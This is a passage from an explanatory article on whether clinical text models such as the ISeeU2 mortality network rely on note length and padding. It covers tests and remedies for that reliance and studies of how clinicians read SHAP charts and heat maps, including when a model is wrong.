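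*MedicalBench* (2026), a test of how well language models extract medical concepts from notes, uses length bands to check whether long notes are harder. GPT-5's accuracy hardly varied with note length. The correlation was 0.02, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07, inside the limit of 0.1 that the study treats as negligible. This is stronger evidence of a negligible correlation than a non-significant result, which could reflect a small sample. But it doesn't rule out reliance on length, because a mortality model could be equally accurate on short and long notes while still using length to predict who will die.

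### Retrain with a mask

A developer can also retrain the network with a padding mask and compare it with the original, using several random seeds for each because AUROC varies between training runs. If the AUROC falls, the padding was improving predictions at that hospital. If it stays the same, the padding was not needed for that performance, although the original network may still have used it.

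A mask does not remove length itself. Suppose it sets the filter outputs to zero at the $p$ filler positions of a 500-position network, but the next layer still has a weight for each position. If each real word adds an average of $a$ to that layer's sum, the total is about

$$a\,(500 - p)$$

which is still a count of the words. Averaging over the real words removes this count, but other traces remain. The average of 400 words varies less from note to note than the average of 40. With max pooling, a longer note has more chances to produce a high value.

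The embedding of a whole text can also depend on the text's length. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and measured how similar the embeddings were to one another, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For one network, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Of two networks trained to compare sentences, similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 for one and barely changed for the other. After subtracting the average embedding, a common correction, similarity for the first network still varied with length. It was high for very short and very long texts and low in between.

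Researchers disagree about what causes length effects in embeddings. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that repeating a text changes its embedding even though the repetition adds no content. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that many effects blamed on length come instead from pooling and from changes of meaning as a text goes on. In either case, a classifier can use the resulting differences.

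### Plant a length rule

An artificial rule shows how readily a type of network learns length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, created one by removing reviews from two large collections, so that the remaining negative reviews tended to be long and the positive ones short. They trained RoBERTa on these reviews and tested it on reviews that followed the same rule and on reviews that reversed it. They repeated this with different amounts of overlap between the lengths of the two classes:

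| Overlap in length | Amazon, same rule | Amazon, reversed | Yelp, same rule | Yelp, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% (unaltered data) | 95% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The numbers are the shares of reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly. With no overlap, it did not use the content of the reviews. Three other transformers behaved the same way on the Yelp reviews. Baillargeon and Lamontagne used software that normally supplies a padding mask, so the networks probably learned length from the real tokens. When the researchers trained one part of RoBERTa at a time, the attention layers learned the length rule completely and the embedding layer did not learn it at all.

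In the *ISeeU2* data, the note lengths of survivors and of patients who died overlap by about 80% under the log-normal estimate. If the two measures of overlap are comparable, a network that read the full notes could rely noticeably on length. The 500-word cap makes this less likely for the network that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez trained.

The same set-up can test an attribution method. The developer trains one network on notes with a planted length rule and another on notes whose length is unrelated to the outcome, then compares their attributions. Without a mask, the padding should have a much larger total score in the first network. With a mask, the padding scores zero in both, so any effect of length has to appear in the words' scores. If the two networks' attributions look alike, the method cannot detect reliance on length, and a normal-looking chart for the hospital's real model is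 no evidence that the model ignores length. A method that detects a perfect rule may miss a weak one, so the planted rule should be about as strong as the suspected one.

### Try a different hospital

The most expensive test is to run the model on patients from a hospital where staff write notes differently. If note length predicts death at the original hospital but not at the new one, a model that relies on length should do worse at the new one.

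Note lengths may be similar at different hospitals, so the developer should compare them first. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) compares two hospitals across 12 categories of notes. One hospital wrote slightly longer notes in most categories, but typical lengths were broadly similar, and some categories existed at only one hospital. A model that relied on length might transfer between these hospitals without a visible problem.

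Testing on older records from the same hospital can take less work than testing at another hospital. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 3 million outpatient notes in which the median length grew by 60.1% between 2009 and 2018. Treatments and patients also change over time, just as they differ between hospitals. A drop in AUROC therefore shows that something did not transfer, and the developer has to repeat the simpler tests on the older records to find out whether it was length.

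### Show length in the explanation

If a network responds to padding, the simplest way to show this is to add up the scores of the filler tokens and report the total for each patient. For the earlier example of a note with 300 filler tokens, a chart could list "padding: −1.5" beside the individual words. The scores must be computed against a baseline other than padding.

Alternatively, the software can treat all the filler as a single player when it calculates the Shapley values. The filler's score can then differ from the sum of its tokens' separate scores. Suppose a note contains 300 filler tokens and the word "stable", and any one of these 301 tokens is enough to lower the output by 1. Calculated separately, each token gets −1/301, so the filler's total is about −0.997. With the filler as one player, "stable" and the filler get −0.5 each. Using a single player is usually better for this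 purpose because the score for "stable" then does not depend on how many filler tokens the software added.

Neither version works for a network with a mask. The developer can instead add the word count as a separate input with its own attribution. This attribution can understate the network's reliance on length if the network also gets length information from the text.

### Hide whole passages

Once length has its own score, the developer still has to check whether the highlighted passages matter. Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, introduced the Masked Sampling Procedure for this purpose, and tested it on a network that assigns diagnoses to long medical documents. It works as follows:

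1. Divide the document into blocks of ten tokens.
2. Replace each block with mask tokens with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and run the network on the result.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, so that each block is hidden about 100 times.
4. For each block, average the fall in the predicted probability over the runs in which it was hidden.
5. Compare this average with many averages from randomly sampled blocks. The p-value is the share of random averages that are larger.

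In one discharge summary, hiding a block that mentioned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, lowered the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation by 0.186 on average (p < 0.001). A low p-value means that a block matters more than a random block from the same document, though other blocks may also have an effect. A typical discharge summary in the study had about 1,430 tokens, or 143 blocks, so about seven blocks could fall below a p-value threshold of 0.05 by chance.

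Two clinicians judged 400 pairs of blocks and diagnoses from each of three methods without knowing which method had chosen them. They considered 18 to 19% of the blocks from the Masked Sampling Procedure informative, compared with 10 to 11% for an earlier method and 2 to 3% for random selection. These ratings measure plausibility, and the clinicians found most blocks uninformative even with the best method. Stremmel and colleagues describe their procedure as up to 100 times faster than the earlier method, but that figure comes from hiding half of the blocks in each run. When the procedure hid 10%, the setting the clinicians assessed, it was about 20 times faster, taking 53 minutes per document instead of nearly 18 hours.

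Replacing a block of words with mask tokens leaves most of the document visible, so the inputs are closer to real notes than those in many Shapley calculations. This method cannot detect reliance on length, because the number of tokens stays the same. But if a model predicts a high risk and no block affects the prediction much more than the others, the model may be relying on something spread over the whole text, such as its length.

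### Remedies and their costs

The best way to remove reliance on padding is usually to mask it and pool over only the real tokens. This takes little work in a transformer because standard software supports it. A convolutional network may need custom code and a different final layer, and its AUROC at the original hospital may fall if the padding was helping it predict.

Putting texts of similar length in the same batch reduces padding and computation. But if length is related to death, some batches will contain many more deaths than others, which can make training less stable. If the padding is not masked, a patient's prediction will also depend on the length of the other notes in the batch.

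Developers can also randomise the amount of text or padding during training. *Representation Before Training* (2026) describes models trained on hospital records with short, random-length runs of padding between hospital stays, averaging seven tokens. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) cut records at random points when training models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, because models trained on complete records gave very variable predictions for incomplete ones. Neither method was intended to remove reliance on length. Random cuts only weaken the link between length and outcome. If every patient in the *ISeeU2* data kept a random fraction of their text, with all fractions equally likely, the estimated AUROC of length would fall from 0.63 to about 0.56. Cutting all notes to lengths drawn from the same distribution would remove more of the signal but also discard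 more medical content.

Another approach penalises the network during training when its attributions give weight to inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant. The original version of this method, called "right for the right reasons", minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \rVert^2$$

plus a penalty on large weights. Here $\ell$ is the usual prediction error and $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. The list $m$ has a 1 for every irrelevant input and a 0 for every relevant one, the symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

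Penalising gradients can fail because a gradient can be close to zero at one point even though the network relies on the input. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find when they slightly change the irrelevant inputs. They report 20% fewer errors than with earlier methods of this kind, on tasks that included text, and needed to mark irrelevant inputs in only a fifth of the training examples. For padding, a mask removes the reliance exactly and with less computation. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that removing known artefacts from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using them. A penalty also needs particular inputs to act on, and note length is not located at any one position.

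Penalizing a model's weights to reduce its reliance on shortcuts can also do harm. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that when a shortcut was correlated with unidentified causes of the outcome, one common penalty moved all the weight onto the shortcut, while another shrank the weights of the shortcut and the real causes together. In a test on intensive-care data, they added artificial shortcuts that closely followed length of stay and found them difficult to remove. Note length may be a similar case, since it could reflect aspects of illness that the record does not otherwise capture.

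Some recent methods correct predictions without retraining the model. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing only the patient's stated gender, which should not have mattered for these diseases, altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. Their method tracks how strongly each layer of the network favours "yes" or "no" and uses the pattern to decide whether to adjust the answer. It corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the correct ones wrong. Even with the method applied, changing the gender altered 38.0% of the answers for hypertension, the most affected disease. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected twice as many errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong, so tests of any remedy should report both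 the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces. The study did not test note length.

Removing copied and templated text comes closer to the problem. Cahoon and colleagues developed software that does this, partly by using the hospital system's own log of which templates and earlier notes each note drew on. In a sample of 1,000 patients, it removed 47.3% of all text. They then trained models on the original and the shortened notes:

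| Prediction | AUROC, original notes | AUROC, shortened notes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-III | 0.712 | 0.708 |

The differences could be due to chance. Removing the text that does most to make length uninformative about the patient barely reduced performance on these tasks. MIMIC-III has no log of copied text, so the software removed only 12% of the text there. For readmission at both hospitals, however, the models trained on shortened notes caught more of the patients who returned but raised more false alarms. The study did not measure how much either set of models relied on length, which models can still use when notes are shortened.

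### When to use length openly

If length improves predictions in the tests at several hospitals and adds to what staff already know, removing it would discard useful information. It is then safer to mask the padding and enter length as a named input. The developer can choose a more sensible measure than a network would learn, such as the number of words staff typed in the past 12 hours, excluding copied and templated text. This looks feasible where the record system keeps a log. Two physicians checked the passages that Cahoon and colleagues' software had marked for removal and attributed at most 6.6% of the characters to the note's author.

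If word count is a separate input to the model, staff can see the same day when a new template sharply raises the average, and they can give every patient the same word count until they have retrained the model. This removes the effect of length only if the rest of the network does not also infer length from the text, so the developer should first repeat the test that swaps notes of equal length, with the word-count input held constant.

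## What happens when clinicians read attributions as reasons?

Doctors rarely see the tests that a developer runs on a model. They see a predicted risk and perhaps a few highlighted words. Suppose a doctor sees that "morphine" has an attribution of +0.8 towards death. The doctor could take this to mean that the model used the word, that patients whose notes contain it die more often, or that morphine is harming the patient.

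| Reading | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the word | Adding "morphine" raises the model's output | Runs of the model, with a stated baseline |
| The word predicts death | Patients whose notes mention morphine die more often, including patients outside the training data | Records of what happened to those patients |
| Morphine causes death | Giving less morphine would lower the risk | A trial, or an analysis with defensible causal assumptions |

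An attribution supports at most the claim that the model used the word. The Shapley formula combines the model's outputs for different sets of words and doesn't include patients' outcomes, so even a network with random weights has Shapley values. A high AUROC doesn't show that a particular word is a medical reason, because it measures the whole model, and an accurate model may still have learned to use that word by chance. Even the claim that the model used the word may be wrong, since a padding baseline can shift the effect of filler onto real words.

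Reading attributions as causes is tempting because it gives doctors something to act on. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* reviews models that forecast a drop in blood pressure after anaesthesia begins. According to the review, SHAP turns a probability into "specific, modifiable targets", such as the dose of propofol (an anaesthetic) and the use of beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart). The review adds that these targets are starting points for clinical reasoning, not instructions for treatment. Anaesthetists already know from pharmacology that propofol lowers blood pressure, so a smaller dose may well help. But people take beta-blockers because they have heart disease or high blood pressure, and an attribution cannot separate the effect of the drug from that of the illness.

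### A simulation with known causes

Nobody knows all the causes of a real patient's illness, so it is hard to check how far a list of attributions differs from them. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, therefore simulated patients and chose the causes themselves. In their simulation, high blood pressure, age and diabetes directly caused kidney disease. Smoking caused it indirectly, by raising blood pressure. Diabetes also led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. Both age and kidney disease made people more likely to be in hospital.

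Carriero and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. They gave it each patient's smoking status, blood pressure status, age and insulin prescriptions, but not whether the patient had diabetes. On 100,000 new patients it reached an AUROC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the actual rates of disease well. They then computed SHAP values, using a random sample of 5,000 training patients as the baseline.

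| Input | True effect on kidney disease | What the SHAP values showed | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk | Least important input | An intermediate (blood pressure) |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients had lower predicted risks | A collider (being in hospital) |
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important input | A confounder (diabetes) |

An intermediate is a step between a cause and its outcome. All the harm from smoking passed through blood pressure, so once the model had the blood pressure, smoking added little information. A doctor who read the list of attributions as a ranking of causes would conclude that smoking hardly matters.

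A collider is something that two other things both cause. Selecting people by a collider can create or reverse a correlation between those causes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Everyone with kidney disease is in hospital, and so are 10% of the other younger people and 50% of the other older people, who have other illnesses. Kidney disease then affects 34% of the hospital's 145 younger patients and 18% of its 550 older patients. Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have the disease in the population, but only about half as likely in the hospital. A model for that hospital should therefore lower its prediction for older patients.

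A confounder causes both the input and the outcome. Diabetes led to insulin prescriptions and to kidney disease, so insulin was a good clue to a diagnosis that was not among the model's inputs. Taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably harm them.

Note length could easily be in the same position as insulin. If severe illness leads both to longer notes and to death, length will help to predict death, but writing shorter notes would not prevent any deaths. Patient selection could also matter. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez included only patients who stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours, so a surprising sign on a word's attribution may be correct for those patients but misleading about patients in general.

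Carriero and colleagues conclude that methods such as SHAP are descriptive rather than explanatory, drawing on the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing patterns in data, predicting outcomes and explaining causes. Simple models have the same limitation. Researchers can inspect all the weights in a regression, but they can usually defend a causal interpretation of at most one.

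Carriero and colleagues built the simulation to contain these three structures, so it cannot show how often such structures mislead people in practice. It does show that a model can predict well even when its attributions contradict the true causes. This weakens a common check, since clinicians often look down the list of important inputs to see if it makes sense. Many would find a list with insulin at the top sensible, because diabetes is a well-known cause of kidney disease. The sign for age would look like a fault, but a developer who "corrected" it would make the predictions worse.

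A list of attributions therefore cannot show whether a model is sound, however plausible or odd the list looks. An odd list is still a good reason to run a test. The padding scores in the intensive-care study were one example, though a padding baseline would have hidden them.

### How people read the charts

Highlighting that shows how important words were to a model is easy to misread. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each from short reviews. The researchers coloured the words at random and asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a particular word had been to the model. The colour showed the answer, so the ratings should have depended only on that. But they also depended on the word's length, its capitalisation and the emotion it expressed, among other things, and short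 words got lower ratings. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also found the effects of word length and capitalisation, using real SHAP values on Wikipedia text. Neither study tested clinicians. If clinicians read heat maps in the same way, they will tend to underrate short words like "no" and "wo" (without), which can reverse the meaning of a finding.

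Clinicians often judge a SHAP chart by whether it matches their own judgment. In interviews with cardiovascular staff, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found strong support for SHAP charts. One clinician approved because the top input, a blood marker of strain on the heart, "matches what I would have guessed". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

In interviews published in 2025 about a planned tool for lung cancer patients, most clinicians wanted an explanation of the tool's recommendations, but few said they could use the one they saw. The tool is meant to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, from scans. Researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient, with measurements of organs, muscles and fat as the inputs. Seven clinicians called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. Several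 wanted one to give patients a reason for treatment. But ten said the chart did not let them judge whether the recommendation was valid. Only two said it did, and both were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans but have little direct contact with these patients.

The sample was small, and the inputs were unusually technical. Because the measurements were unfamiliar, the interviewees at least knew that they could not check the chart. Every clinician recognises the words in nursing notes, so seeing "stable" or "family" highlighted does not alert them to this problem.

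### Acceptance and accuracy

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested SHAP explanations on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each case, they made a decision, saw the software's recommendation and then decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Each format covered six cases, and the order of the formats varied.

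The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{initial decision}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{initial decision}}$$

For example, if a doctor plans to order four units of blood, sees a recommendation of two and settles on three, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it fully.

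| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows (in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents (in earlier training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Usability rating, 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

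The clinical explanation increased acceptance the most. The average weight was roughly 0.50 with the result alone, 0.61 with SHAP added, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. Senior doctors changed most. The differences among fellows and in surgical departments could be due to chance. The clinical explanation always came with a SHAP chart, so the study can't show whether it would have worked as well without one.

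Weight of advice measures how far a doctor adopts a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. If a model relied on padding, a fluent clinical explanation could make doctors more likely to follow its errors.

Favourable ratings of an explanation are also weak evidence of how it affects people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite research that found no correlation between how useful people said an explanation was and how much it influenced them. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions, but cautions against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit.

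Clinicians may not mind when explanations contradict each other. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. They showed the clinicians alerts about deteriorating patients, each with two explanations that listed different factors or ranked them differently. The clinicians were not very concerned as long as the alert was right. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Twelve of the 14 said or implied that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking.

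That attitude is reasonable when an alert is correct, as all the alerts in the interviews were. It would be less safe with a model that had learned an artefact. An explanation that matched the doctor's thinking would then increase trust in the model, whether or not it described what the model had done.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice a model's faulty reasoning if they could see it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a direct test of this idea, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023.

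In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did two cases without help, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that influenced each prediction.

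Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians worse off than with no model.

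The result is discouraging because the fault was visible in the heat maps. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. An artefact in a nursing note is usually harder to see.

When a study finds a benefit, readers need to check what it tested. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow the advice would improve their accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional increase with the heat map was not statistically significant.

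Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared explanations when the model was right with explanations when it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or an explanation written by a large language model. These are the changes in their accuracy, in percentage points:

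| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy was higher with them because the model was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same but the model was right only half the time, written explanations would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points and the prediction alone by 3. The overall differences between the four formats were not statistically significant, but when the model was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy more than the prediction alone did, and that difference was statistically significant.

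In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

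Another possible reason is that the physicians had little accuracy to lose, if they were about as inaccurate as the model on the photographs it got wrong. The expertise explanation has some support, though, because 320 medical students deferred to the model more on the same task. The written explanations also made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model.

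Seeing the model's answer before giving their own also affected physicians. With written explanations, it raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the model was right. This is a rough measure of deference, because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Final accuracy was about the same whether physicians saw the model's answer before or after giving their own. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

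None of these experiments showed clinicians a highlighted note from a model that had learned an artefact such as padding. The studies of blood products and cachexia used SHAP, but they measured acceptance and understanding. The experiments by Jabbour's and Xu's teams included wrong predictions, but they used images and no SHAP values. Many papers publish SHAP charts without testing them on clinicians, as *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay in Atrial Fibrillation* acknowledges about its own charts.

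### What the display leaves out

Even a careful reader can judge only what the chart shows. Suppose a 200-word note is padded with 300 filler tokens, each with a score of −0.005. The ten highest-scoring words add 0.9 to the log-odds of death, the other 190 words add 1.2, and the padding subtracts 1.5, so the prediction is 0.6 above the baseline.

SHAP's bar chart shows ten inputs by default, so no filler token would have its own bar. The bar chart in shapiq, another package for Shapley values, combines the inputs it doesn't show into one bar. Here that bar would be labelled "Sum of 490 other features", with a value of 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. It would look negligible, although it contains a padding effect larger than the combined effect of all ten displayed words.

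A heat map that prints only the words of the note leaves out the padding. The scores shown would then add up to 2.1, although the prediction is only 0.6 above the baseline. A reader could find the missing −1.5 by subtraction if given the baseline output, the prediction and all the word scores, but not from colours alone. The heat maps in *ISeeU2* at least showed the padding, as asterisks.

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez removed stopwords before training, so the words missing from their heat maps never reached the network. But removing stopwords only from the finished chart can hide a possible artefact, such as the underscores in the kidney stone summaries.

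Smoothing makes such filtering riskier. Suppose a row of underscores between "afebrile" and "stable" scores −0.5, and both words score zero. With the smoothing weights from *ISeeU2*, the underscores would appear as −0.2 and each word as −0.1. If the software then removed symbols from the display, the doctor would see two reassuring medical words in the colour for survival, even though neither affected the prediction.

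Colour scales can mislead in a similar way. If the software gives the strongest colour to the highest score in each note, a note whose words barely affected the prediction will look as vivid as one whose words determined it. All these choices make a chart easier to read, and most also make it look more medical.

### The case for developers

Attributions may still help the people who build models. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, says they let staff detect implausible model behaviour, but warns that they are approximations and do not describe causes. Carriero and colleagues also accept auditing and looking for hypotheses as good reasons to compute attributions.

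*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* suggests that developers check global attributions for inputs with disproportionate weight, such as race or length of stay, which could indicate bias. It also suggests splitting the predictions into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then comparing the main inputs in each group. An input that dominates the false positives but not the true positives is a good place to start looking for a fault.

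Developers are much better placed than a doctor at the bedside to use attributions. They can pool the scores of thousands of patients, as Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did for the filler tokens, and they can change the input and rerun the model. A doctor has one patient, one chart and little time. An attribution can be a useful lead for a developer even if it is wrong half the time, because checking it takes only some computation, but a doctor who acts on a misleading one may treat the wrong illness.

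According to the checklist, the same inputs may dominate both correct and incorrect predictions. Padding could easily be one of them. If patients with short notes usually survive, padding will contribute to many correct predictions of survival, and also to missed deaths among patients whose nurses had no time to write. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions would then not single out padding, so the developer would have to vary the amount of padding and see whether the predictions change.
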